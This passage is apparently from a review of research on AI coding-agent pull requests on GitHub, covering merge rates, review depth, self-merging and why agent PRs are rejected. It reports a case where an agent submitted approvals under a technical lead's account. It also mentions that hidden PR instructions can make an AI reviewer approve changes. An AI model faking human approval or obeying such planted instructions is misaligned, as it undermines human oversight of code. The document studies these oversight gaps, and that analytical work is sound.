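Larger changes are less likely to merge. Nachuma and Zibran found this after controlling for the agent and for whether anyone had reviewed the PR. Destefanis and colleagues found it for every agent they studied, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Larger changes are harder to review, but they may also be more ambitious and so more likely to go wrong, and these correlations can't separate these two explanations.

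The receiving project may matter more than any visible feature of the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow software. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent PRs accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the fix made as much difference. Acceptance also rose with experience of the particular agent, from 37% where the project had never seen it to 70% where the project had merged at least 20 of its PRs. For Dependabot, Alfadel and colleagues similarly found that a project's past acceptance was the best predictor of a fast merge.

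Russo found that differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agent PRs took to close or merge, even after adjusting for the change, the agent and the project's visible attributes. In 280 projects with both agent and human PRs, the variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agent PRs as for human ones (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). For waits of several hours, the typical wait in a project one standard deviation slower than average was about 2.8 times as long as in an average project for agent PRs, and 2.2 times as long for human PRs. Projects also differed more in how often they rejected agent PRs than in how often they rejected human ones.

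This may be because projects use agents for different kinds of work, rather than because they disagree about how to review agents. Russo found a similar pattern in PR size, which the PR's author sets before anyone reviews it.

Agent PRs often come from project insiders. In Russo's comparison, project owners or members launched at least 43.8% of the agent PRs and wrote 27.8% of the human PRs. Insiders can often merge their own work. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of the merged agent PRs, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones.

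The 77.5% figure probably understates how often developers merge their own PRs when they submit agent work under their own names. Copilot and Devin submit PRs from their own accounts, so a developer who merges one doesn't count as its submitter. If neither bot ever merged its own PRs, submitters merged about 97% of the merged PRs from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. For these three tools, a high merge rate mostly reflects how often developers went through with changes they had submitted themselves.

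### The same developers with and without an agent

A fairer comparison would hold the developer and the project fixed. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to this with Claude Code in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They searched for PRs with the tool's "Generated with Claude Code" line, opened between late February and the end of April 2025 in projects with at least 10 stars. They then sampled PRs without that line by the same developers in the same projects. This gave them 567 closed agent PRs and 567 closed human PRs from 157 projects.

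| | Claude Code PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Merged PRs taken without revision | 54.9% | 58.5% |

The 7-point gap in merge rates is statistically significant. Projects did not merge 16.2% of the agent PRs, nearly twice the 9.0% for human PRs. The times to merge did not differ significantly. Projects merged 46% of the agent PRs and 53% of the human PRs as first submitted (first and last rows combined).

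These agent PRs were merged much more often than Claude Code's PRs in the AIDev subset, where the merge rate was 59%. The AIDev figure counts open PRs as unmerged, which explains some of the difference. The matched sample also comes from people who regularly contribute their own work to the project. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 agent PRs because they couldn't find enough human PRs by the same developers, so the sample leaves out much of the work of developers who had handed nearly everything to the agent or had barely contributed before.

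The study design doesn't control for the task. Developers choose what to give an agent, and they might try it on work they don't much need or on changes they would never have attempted themselves. Among the merged PRs that the researchers classified by hand, 18.8% of the agent PRs involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. The agent PRs were also more likely to combine several purposes (39.9% against 12.2%). Developers had opened 5 of the 92 unmerged agent PRs only to run the automated checks. For 64.1% of the 92, nobody gave a reason for the closure.

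If developers sometimes deleted the Claude Code line, some of the matched PRs counted as human contain agent code, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

A PR counted as merged "without revision" if it had a single commit when it merged. This measure is loose, because a PR would still count if a developer had spent an hour correcting Claude Code's output before opening it. The similar rates of 54.9% and 58.5% therefore show only that agent and developer work needed further commits about equally often once a developer was willing to submit it, not that the agent's first attempt was nearly as good as the developer's.

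### Does more review go with more merging?

Two studies of the same AIDev subset seem to disagree about how review relates to merging. Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review correlated most strongly with merging. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of merging for agent PRs and 2.7% higher odds for human PRs. Over ten comments, this would compound to about 25% lower odds for an agent PR and 31% higher odds for a human one.

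Both studies used logistic regression, which estimates how each variable shifts the odds of a merge while holding the others constant, but they included different variables.

| | Nachuma and Zibran | Yoshioka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | merged or closed, open PRs left out | merged or not, open PRs counted as not merged |
| Measure of review | whether there was any review, and the time to the first one | 26 features of reviews and discussion, including the number of comments |
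| Whether the submitter merged the PR | not included | included |
| Human PRs | none | separate model of 6,618 |

Much of the conflict disappears once whether a PR was reviewed is separated from how many comments it received. An approval counts as a review on GitHub, and some projects require one before merging, so nearly all merged PRs in those projects have a review. Further comments are more likely to mean that something needs fixing.

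Some comments on agent PRs also steer the agent, so a long thread can record repeated failed attempts. A human author who spots the same problem can often fix it directly. This might explain why the sign differs between agents and humans, though neither study counted steering comments separately.

The models' different treatment of open PRs shifts the results in the same direction. Yoshioka and colleagues' model counts an agent PR with a long, unfinished discussion as evidence linking comments to a lower chance of merging, while the other model excludes it.

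Their estimate for comments also depends on the model's other variables. The model holds many other measures of review constant, so the effect of one more comment is hard to interpret. Among agent PRs, the estimated odds of merging were also 5,419 times higher when the submitter and the person who merged the PR were the same. A ratio that large usually means that the variable partly records the outcome, as it would if the data named a merger only for merged PRs.

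Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 agent PRs, half of them merged, and concluded that successful PRs go through a loop in which reviewers give concrete feedback and the agent acts on it. They put all 30 merged PRs in this category. A representative sample is unlikely to show this pattern, because people merge most agent PRs within minutes. The researchers selected the PRs partly on purpose rather than entirely at random, and they seem to have picked ones with discussion. The result describes how agent PRs get merged when people discuss them.

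Neither study shows that reviewing an agent PR makes it more or less likely to merge. A better test would model approvals, requests for changes and steering comments separately, and compare PRs within the same project.

### What time to merge can prove

How tight a limit a short time to merge sets on reading depends on the size of the change. If somebody merges 500 changed lines 11 minutes after the PR opens, the slowest speed at which one person could have read them all is

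500 lines / 11 minutes × 60 = 2,727 lines per hour.

That is about 1.3 seconds per line, which leaves no time to open another file or think about what a function does. Either nobody read the whole change carefully, or somebody had read it before the PR was opened.

The limit is much less informative for small or slow PRs. A 50-line change merged after six minutes implies only 500 lines per hour, and a 500-line change merged after a week implies about three. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, found that information available when a PR opened explained its time to merge only modestly, and they suspect that reviewers' availability and the project's routines play a large part.

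Very fast merges are common among agent PRs. Russo found that 57.7% of the merged PRs in the AIDev subset merged within six minutes of opening. The merged PRs with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In projects with both agent and human PRs, 9.6% of agent PRs merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human PRs.

The time from opening a PR to merging it excludes any reading a Codex user did beforehand, so a merge within minutes doesn't show that nobody read the change. For Copilot, this measure overstates the time available for review because it starts when the agent opens its draft, before there is any finished code to read. Measuring from the last commit to the merge would give a tighter limit on review time for both tools, but would still exclude any earlier reading.

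### Have the rates moved?

The newer AIDev release runs to October 2025, three months later than the main one, and its pooled merge rate is lower. Yu and colleagues report that 67.6% of its 71,677 PRs had merged, counting open ones as unmerged, compared with 71.5% before. Yet the rates for most agents went up or stayed the same:

- Codex went from 82.6% to 82.9%
- Copilot from 43.0% to 50.8%
- Devin from 53.8% to 55.1%
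- Claude Code from about 59% to 65.4%
- Cursor fell from about 65% to 52.4%

The pooled merge rate dropped because Codex's share of the PRs shrank from 65% to 50%. If the mix of agents had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have risen slightly, to 72.5%. The newer release also covers more than twice as many projects, so changes in individual agents' rates may reflect which projects people used them in.

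Other studies found that agent merge rates changed little in 2025. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and estimated that 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7% of closed agent PRs were merged in each part, with no significant differences. The merge rate for human PRs in those projects stayed at about 85%. In weekly data to July 2025, Pinna and colleagues found a consistent rise only for Devin, of about 0.8 percentage points per week.

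The factors that predict a merge may be less stable over time than the average merge rate. Yu and colleagues built a model that used only the agent, the type of task and the number of earlier agent PRs in the project. Given one merged and one unmerged PR, it ranked the merged one higher 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 64% when they trained the same kind of model on earlier PRs and tested it on later ones.

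Decision times have changed more clearly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full PR histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. The median time to merge for agent PRs rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to between 2 and 3 hours in early 2026. For human PRs it rose from about 5 hours to 8. Agent PRs were still merged faster, but by a factor of about three, down from more than ten.

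The true slowdown may be even larger, because PRs opened shortly before the data ended were counted only if they merged quickly. But it isn't clear that people now take longer over the same kind of PR. Agarwal and colleagues give one trend for all agents together. If Codex's share fell in their projects as it did in AIDev, the median would have risen even without any change in how people review. Separate trends for each agent, within the same projects, would show how much of the slowdown comes from slower review rather than a changing mix of agents.

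## How much human review agent pull requests receive

Comments and approvals are more direct evidence of human review than time to merge. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) counted the comments on all 33,596 agent PRs in AIDev's detailed subset. It found no recorded review on 61.4% of them, comments only from AI tools on 22.7%, and human participation on the remaining 15.9%.

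Duma and colleagues also compared agent and human PRs from the same repositories and found that people took part about equally often in both. Without that comparison, the earlier figures would suggest that people mostly accept agent code with little review. The table gives shares of all PRs in each group, merged or not.

| | Agent PRs, all popular repositories | Agent PRs, shared repositories | Human PRs, shared repositories |
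|---|---|---|---|
| Number of PRs | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI comments only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Human and AI comments | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Human comments only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The overall figure of 15.9% has no human benchmark. Outside the shared repositories, people took part in only 10.2% of the 23,980 agent PRs. AIDev includes only a sample of human PRs, and none from these repositories, so it has no data on how often people comment on each other's work there. Many of these repositories may be projects where one developer works mostly alone and seldom comments on anything. In the shared repositories, which do have a human benchmark, there is no sign that people take part less often because an agent wrote the code.

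The comparison is still rough. Duma and colleagues pooled the PRs from all the shared repositories, so a project with hundreds of agent PRs and three human ones mainly affects the agent results. They also didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

### What the count leaves out

Duma and colleagues count a PR without comments as unreviewed, even if someone clicked "Approve" without writing anything. They probably missed some written reviews too. Their total of 39,122 comments exactly matches the size of AIDev's table of general PR comments, which suggests that they used only that table. Detailed criticism is likely to be in the two other tables that Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) list alongside it in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, one with 28,875 formal reviews and the other with 26,868 comments on specific lines of code.

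Excluding bots and blank entries, the three tables together contain 7,408 agent PRs with a comment, or 22.1% of the subset, compared with 15.9% in the narrower count. The broader count still leaves out approvals without text.

The average number of comments per PR also varies widely between agents. Dividing each agent's comments by its PRs gives 3.3 for Copilot, 2.0 for Claude Code, 1.4 for Devin, 0.8 for Cursor and 0.17 for Codex. Most PRs in the subset come from Codex, so their low comment counts largely determine the overall result. Codex users often revise the work in private, so some of the 61.4% reflects where people talk to the agent rather than how closely they check its code.

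### Steering comments

In the shared repositories, people took part in agent and human PRs about equally often, but steering comments made up 25.9% of human comments on agent PRs and only 1.6% of those on human PRs.

Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with fixed text patterns, applied in order:

1. A comment that pairs an agent's name with a command such as "fix" or "rebase" is a steering comment.
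2. A comment that gives a command to CI or another automated service, such as "/rebase", is an automation comment.
3. Every other comment by a person is human review.

The last category counts any human comment that isn't a command to a machine as human review, whether it is detailed criticism of a design or just "thanks", "done" or "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The researchers had planned a separate category for such brief remarks, but merged the two because annotators often disagreed about which comments belonged in it. An "LGTM" doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code, if at all.

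The researchers checked the patterns by relabeling 800 comments by hand, and they agreed with the software on 96.5% of them. Among 400 comments the software had classed as human review, they found only 10 steering comments.

The bigger problem is that steering and reviewing overlap. A comment like "@copilot fix the null check, it fails on an empty list" would count as steering, even though the developer has found a bug. A bare "LGTM" would count as review. Subtracting the steering share from human participation therefore doesn't show how much scrutiny took place.

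It does show that agent PRs received fewer human comments despite equal participation. Excluding steering and automation comments, agent PRs in the shared repositories averaged 0.43 human comments, compared with 0.74 for human PRs.

The shortage of human-only review on agent PRs may partly result from how Duma and colleagues classify comments. They don't separate the agent that wrote the PR from AI tools that review it. If a person asks Copilot for a change to its PR and Copilot replies, the study could count a human-only review as a mixed one.

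### Who counts as the author?

In their mining study, Agarwal and colleagues classified merged PRs by which people took part in the review thread. They then averaged the percentages across projects so that the largest projects wouldn't dominate.

| People in the review thread | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
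| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of PRs with no human review is again similar for agents and people. It is about half the share Duma and colleagues found, probably because this study covers only merged PRs and counts reviews as well as comments.

Whether agent PRs receive more or less independent review than human PRs depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author, and only the last two rows are independent review:

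- Agent PRs: 4.6 + 20.8 = 25.4%
- Human PRs: 18.7 + 29.3 = 48.0%

If the agent is the author, the developer becomes a second pair of eyes, so the 40.1% counts too:

- Agent PRs: 40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8 = 65.5%
- Human PRs: 48.0%, as before

The lower figure, 25.4%, is the better guide to whether anyone outside the work checked it. The developer who requested the patch chose the task, may have approved the approach and probably wants the work finished. A colleague doesn't start with those commitments and learns about the change by reviewing it. The lower figure also fits GitHub's rule that a requester's approval of a Copilot PR doesn't count toward the required number of approvals. The second definition still has some merit, because a developer who reads an agent's patch didn't write it and may notice mistakes that the agent missed.

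The 65.5% figure is also based on the assumption that the developer read the code. Taking part in the thread doesn't show that they did, because their only comment may have been an instruction to the agent. On a human PR, the author's own comments wouldn't normally count as a review.

When Agarwal and colleagues compared agent and human PRs within 1,553 projects, author-only threads were still more common on agent PRs. The difference therefore isn't just a result of agents being popular in projects where people work alone.

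### Review has become more common

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% in February 2026, while the share for human PRs stayed at about 14%. These monthly rates are calculated over all PRs, whereas the 34.5% in the table gives every project equal weight and includes the early months.

The median project's rate of merging agent PRs without any recorded review was close to zero in every month. The decline in unreviewed merging came from projects that merged all their agent PRs without review, which fell from 34% of projects with agent PRs in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

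More agent PRs received some human attention, but independent review grew much less. Some of the added attention may have been people steering the agents. The mix of agents may also have changed. Replacing Codex PRs with Copilot PRs would lead to comments in more threads even if people reviewed the same way. Agarwal and colleagues note that the trend contrasts with a finding that individual reviewers comment less and approve more over time.

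Projects that merged some PRs without review did so for 69% of agents' test PRs, 41% of their refactoring PRs and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human PRs ranged only from 8% to 14%, depending on the type of change. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects are deciding which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. That would be sensible, but skipping review of tests is riskier than it looks, because a test that checks very little can let unsound changes pass CI later.

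### One person from start to finish

Raida (2026) reports in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* that one developer usually both reviews and modifies an agent's work. The study covers 25,264 closed pull requests from Codex, Copilot and Claude Code in AIDev's popular repositories. In 19,488 of them, or 77.1%, the same person was the only reviewer and the only human committer. The paper prints 78.9%, which doesn't match its counts. Another 9.8% of the pull requests had one reviewer and no human commits.

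This seems to contradict the finding that people took part in only 15.9% of agent PRs in the same dataset, but different definitions explain much of the conflict. Raida counts anyone who merged or closed a PR as a participant, while Duma and colleagues don't count a merge without comment as review.

The claim that these developers modified the code is also doubtful. Raida treats a commit as human unless it carries an agent's or bot's name, and Codex, which produced most of these PRs, leaves almost no trace in commits. A developer who submitted Codex's work unchanged and then merged it could therefore appear to have both edited and reviewed it. The data do support the claim that one person handled most of these PRs from start to finish.

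Raida told Help Net Security, for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that even small teams with more than 30 agent PRs in three months mostly relied on a single reviewer. Merge rates were nearly the same, at 81.2% with one reviewer and 80.3% with several. These rates aren't directly comparable, because single reviewers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled fixes. A second reviewer may also improve a change without blocking it.

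Human PRs often lack independent approval too. *Merged, Not Measured* compared 1,059 agent PRs with 953 human PRs that the same maintainers had reviewed. An account other than the author's approved 35% of the agent PRs and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged nearly all the approved PRs in both groups. Among PRs without that approval, they merged 12% of the agent PRs but 61% of the human PRs, and the author usually did the merging. The data company Airbyte's repository merged 152 of 162 human PRs, although other people had approved 17 of them.

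In these projects, the lack of approval held back agents more than people because many of the people could merge their own work.

An approval under a person's name may come from an agent. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a fintech startup where, for 27% of merges over two weeks, the only approvals were ones an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

### What reviewers say

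Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, grouped 19,450 comments on specific lines of agent code into 12 themes. According to the summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, the most common theme was whether the code worked correctly, followed by refactoring, documentation and style. Reviews with comments on specific lines evidently address the substance of the code.

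However, such comments appear on only 3,177 PRs, or 9.5% of AIDev's detailed subset, and some come from AI reviewers. The study has no human-written PRs for comparison. Its themes describe what human and AI reviewers discuss when they comment on agent code, but not what people usually check.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* counted comments that name existing code the PR hadn't touched, as one sign of human knowledge. It excluded comments by bots and by each PR's own author. In one example, an agent had changed some documentation, and the reviewer suggested featuring a different function already defined elsewhere in the project. Among 92,042 comments on agent PRs, 6.5% contained such a reference. The true share is probably higher, because the detection software misses many references.

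These comments show that some reviewers consider how a change fits into the wider project. References to the wider project were more common in larger repositories for both agent and human PRs, and the study found no robust difference between the two kinds of PR. Reviewers who comment on an agent's code therefore seem to consider the wider project much as they do when commenting on a person's code.

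Studies differ on whether agent PRs receive more discussion than human PRs. Agarwal and colleagues found no review comments on 50.2% of agent PRs, compared with 37.9% of human PRs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agent PRs received more comments on average. Both findings can be true if many agent PRs receive no comments and a few receive a lot.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more review rounds for agent code than for human code. For this comparison, the study identified agent code by the account that opened the PR, so the result mostly concerns agents with their own accounts, such as Copilot.

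The extra rounds may reflect repeated instructions to the agent rather than closer scrutiny. Nachuma and Zibran found that the number of iterations did little to explain whether a PR was merged once they had accounted for other signs of collaboration.

Miku Watanabe and colleagues compared PRs that the same developers submitted with and without Claude Code. Of 214 merged Claude Code PRs that needed revision during review, 47.7% had bug fixes and 29.0% had documentation updates. The counts don't show whether a reviewer, the developer or a failed test exposed the problems in the first version.

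### AI reviewers

AI tools increasingly review PRs as well as write them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent PRs opened between 2024 and April 2026 and found that 8.8% of them had an AI review. The number of agent PRs with an AI review grew from under 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third quarter.

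The 8.8% is much lower than the 34.7% of PRs that have AI comments in AIDev's popular repositories. This may be partly because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb count only reviewers they could identify from a fixed set of products. Popular projects may also be more likely to install AI reviewers, and the 34.7% may include replies from the agent that wrote the PR.

The same product wrote and reviewed the code on most AI-reviewed PRs (208,145, compared with 45,269 reviewed by a different product). The median wait for the first review was 4.7 minutes when the same product reviewed the code and 1.2 minutes when a different one did. Reviews this fast can give a PR an active thread before any person has seen it, so researchers who don't separate human comments from AI ones will overstate human oversight.

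PRs with only AI reviews merge less often. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) studied agent PRs that had line comments but no formal approval or request for changes.

| Reviewers | PRs | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Humans only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Excluding open PRs narrows the gap from 23 percentage points to about 20, with merge rates of 56.4% and 76.0%. The remaining gap doesn't show that AI reviews are worse, because AI reviewers often comment automatically, while people choose which PRs to review. If a developer abandons an experiment, an AI tool may be its only reviewer. The lack of human interest would then explain both the AI-only review and the failure to merge.

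A lower merge rate can also be a sign of good review, because a reviewer who finds serious bugs should prevent some merges. To compare reviewers, researchers would need to know which problems each one found and missed in similar code.

Chowdhury and Ferdous suggest that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. In 59 of the 98 closed PRs with only AI reviews, at most 30% of the comments contained keywords for important problems such as crashes, security flaws or poor performance. They didn't measure this for merged PRs or for human reviewers, so comments on merged PRs might be just as noisy. A useful comment that didn't contain a keyword also counted as noise.

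Zhong and colleagues provide better evidence that AI and human reviews differ in usefulness. Projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Over 95% of AI comments concerned defects or code improvements, while people also asked questions, discussed tests and explained the project. However, nearly all of the AI reviews covered code classed as human-written, and developers may ignore a correct suggestion from a tool that comments too much. The data end in November 2025, so they are weak evidence about the latest AI reviewers.

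Shorter review delays have not clearly come with better reviews either. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that some forms of collaboration with AI agents were associated with shorter review delays in projects that adopted AI gradually or took up agents quickly. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that that study covered 1.02 million reviewed PRs from 207 projects and found no link between agent involvement and better review quality.

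### Should agents replace human inspection?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that projects should stop requiring people to review routine changes. The argument has three steps. First, agents can serve every purpose of review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, at lower cost. Second, requiring people to review agent code gives false assurance, because reviewers approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, and they can't keep up with the volume. Third, as AI reviewers improve, people catch fewer additional defects, but their time still costs as much. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and involve a person only when that agent is uncertain or the change is high-risk.

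The point about false assurance is serious. If only a quarter of merged agent PRs in a typical project involve anyone besides the developer who invoked the agent, a nominal review requirement may provide little independent checking. The point about volume is also consistent with the finding that small teams kept a single reviewer no matter how many PRs their agents opened. But neither point shows that an AI reviewer would do better, and a project could instead focus its human reviewers on fewer, riskier changes.

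Monperrus presents no new data and offers only indirect evidence for the central claims. Much of that evidence concerns how well agents solve programming tasks, which is a different skill from finding flaws in a plausible solution. For the claim that people rubber-stamp agent code, Monperrus cites a 2015 paper on review at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed.

The case is also weaker for the social purposes of review. Monperrus suggests that agents can spread knowledge by writing explanations and summaries at merge time. These help only if somebody reads them, whereas a required reviewer has at least some reason to look at the change. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and might need more mentoring or pair programming to replace them.

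Monperrus answers several objections about safety. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, especially when both are the same product. Monperrus proposes using several independent models and specialized security reviewers. Someone could also hide instructions in a PR that tell the AI reviewer to approve it, and Monperrus acknowledges that no defense fully solves this.

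The proposal to involve people only when needed works if the AI reviewer is uncertain about the changes it gets wrong. If it confidently approves a faulty change that nobody has marked as high-risk, no person will see the change before it is merged. Measuring how often that happens would require people to check a random sample of the changes the AI reviewer approved.

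## Studies of why agent pull requests are closed, often without a reason

GitHub doesn't require an explanation when somebody closes a PR, so researchers have studied why agent PRs are rejected by reading samples of closed PRs one at a time. Most studies found no explanation for between a third and two thirds of the rejections, though in one study fewer than a tenth were unexplained. An unexplained rejection could mean that a reviewer considered the PR and refused it, or that a developer discarded an attempt nobody had read.

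### How researchers classify the reasons

Researchers first draw a random sample of PRs. Several of these studies chose a sample large enough to estimate percentages to within five points at 95% confidence. For a set of 1,497 PRs, that means sampling 306. The researchers then choose categories such as "duplicate" or "failed tests", either borrowing them from earlier work or developing them while reading a first batch. Two annotators usually label each PR separately, then settle disagreements through discussion or with the help of a third person.

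Simple agreement between annotators can be misleading when one category is very common. If two people each assigned 60% of PRs to "no reason given" at random, they would agree on that label for 36% of PRs without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators in Watanabe and colleagues' study agreed on 68.5% of 92 rejected Claude Code PRs. Their kappa was only 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Together, these figures imply that the annotators would have agreed on just under 40% of the PRs by chance.

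Kappa can rise a lot as annotators settle their rules. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), kappa was 0.55 for the first 50 PRs and 0.91 across 100 once the annotators had refined the categories. Each annotator then labeled another 250 PRs alone. A high kappa shows that annotators applied the same rules, but they may still have missed the maintainer's reason. Two annotators who both treat a failed test as the reason for a closure will agree even if the maintainer never looked at the test.

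### Failures, workflow reasons and unexplained closures

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta and colleagues read 717 closed agent PRs from projects with at least 500 stars. They sorted the 353 rejected ones into three groups, with a kappa of about 0.90:

- 126 (35.7%) showed an agent failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work
- 110 (31.2%) had a workflow reason, such as a duplicate, a newer replacement, inactivity or a PR opened only as a test
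- 117 (33.1%) had no observable reason

Peralta and colleagues conclude that agent failures did not cause most rejections, but this depends on the rejections with no visible reason. The true share is between 35.7%, if none of those were agent failures, and 68.8%, if all of them were. Among the 236 rejections with a visible reason, agent failures make up 53%.

They also read 364 merged PRs. In 28, a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised the code. In another 28, a reviewer added commits before the merge, often to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions. Neither happened in 288 (79.1%), and the other 20 had records too unclear to classify.

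| Agent | Rejected PRs read | Agent failure | Workflow reason | No visible reason | Merged PRs read | Feedback loop or reviewer's commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 113 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 167 | 1% |
| Devin | 153 | 24% | 45% | 31% | 107 | 23% |
| Copilot | 57 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 49 | 59% |
| Cursor | 22 | 68% | 5% | 27% | 33 | 3% |
| Claude Code | 8 | 13% | 50% | 38% | 8 | 0% |

The agents differ much more in how their merged PRs were handled than in how often their rejections went unexplained. Copilot and Devin account for 54 of the 56 merged PRs with visible reviewer involvement. This is expected for Copilot, because its revisions mostly happen in public. Excluding Codex lowers the share of merges with neither a feedback loop nor a reviewer's commit from 79% to 62%.

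These merges may still have been reviewed. A reviewer who read the whole change, found nothing wrong and clicked "Approve" would leave neither a feedback loop nor a commit. *Merged, Not Measured* found that human code is also commonly merged without another person's visible approval.

### Why estimates of silence differ so much

Other studies of AIDev's detailed subset report very different shares of rejected PRs with no explanation. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 654 rejected PRs and found no explanation for 67.9%. This sample included 109 human PRs, and the rate for the 545 agent PRs alone was 69.0%. They sampled each agent equally, so weighting the agents by their actual numbers of rejections would raise the agent rate to about 72%.

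*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found no feedback on 38.8% of 219 rejected security PRs. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) read 326 rejected bug fixes for *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* and found much lower shares, with no stated rationale for 4.0% and no review for 4.6%. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah and colleagues) also covers bug fixes, but found no clear reason for 49.3% of the rejections.

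| Study | Rejected agent PRs | Minimum stars | Main evidence for a reason | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 100 | review discussion | 69.0% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92, Claude Code only | 10 | comments and discussion | 64.1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 fixes, without Codex | 100 | discussion, CI results, outside material | 49.3% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 100 | any meaningful human interaction, or a visible fault | 40.6% |
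| Rabbi and colleagues | 219, security only | 100 | maintainers' comments | 38.8% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 500 | comments, CI results, how the PR closed | 33.1% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 fixes | 100 | the same, plus code, commits and linked issues | 8.6% |

Peralta and colleagues say they removed PRs without any human comment, but this can explain only part of why their share of unexplained rejections is low. The filter removed 15% of the rejected PRs. Even if all of those were closed without a stated reason, adding them back would raise the unexplained share from 33% to only 43%.

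The filter also seems to have missed most of the PRs it was meant to remove. It left 9,799 PRs, while Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 5,350 agent PRs across AIDev's whole detailed subset, which includes smaller projects. The filter probably removed PRs that only bots had commented on and kept those with no comments. That would explain why a third of the rejections in a supposedly human-reviewed sample had no visible reason.

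The star threshold may also matter. Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 64.1% of rejected Claude Code PRs in projects with at least 10 stars. Nakashima and colleagues studied larger projects and found no explanation for 49.5% of the tool's rejected PRs. Developers in small projects may have nobody to explain a closure to. But the two studies also cover different periods, and the low kappa in the first study makes its figure less reliable.

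The definition of a reason seems to matter most. Abujadallah and colleagues sampled from 1,497 rejected fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and classed 49% as unexplained or unreviewed closures. Leaving out Codex, Alam and colleagues sampled from the same 1,497 PRs, but their rate was 10%. Different agents, projects or filters can't explain this gap.

Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from tracing linked issues. Alam and colleagues checked whether another merged PR had fixed the same bug, and found that one had in 27% of these closures. Abujadallah and colleagues found that only 5.9% were superseded. If a developer silently closes a PR after a colleague fixes the bug elsewhere, researchers can find the reason by checking the linked issue but not by reading the PR's discussion.

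The broader approach can also identify reasons that played no part in the decision to close a PR. For example, a PR might fail its tests because its submitter lost interest before finishing it, in which case the failed tests didn't cause the rejection. Alam and colleagues attribute 50 of 91 rejections of Codex fixes to test failures and say that reviewers explicitly mentioned these failures. This is hard to reconcile with Nakashima and colleagues' finding that 82.6% of rejected Codex PRs had no explanatory feedback.

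The higher figures are therefore better evidence of how often people explained a rejection, while the lower ones are closer to how often an outsider could guess the reason.

### Are human pull requests closed silently too?

People close human PRs without explanation almost as often as they do agent PRs. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 62.4% of rejected human PRs had no feedback, compared with 69.0% of rejected agent PRs. With only 109 human PRs, a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18).

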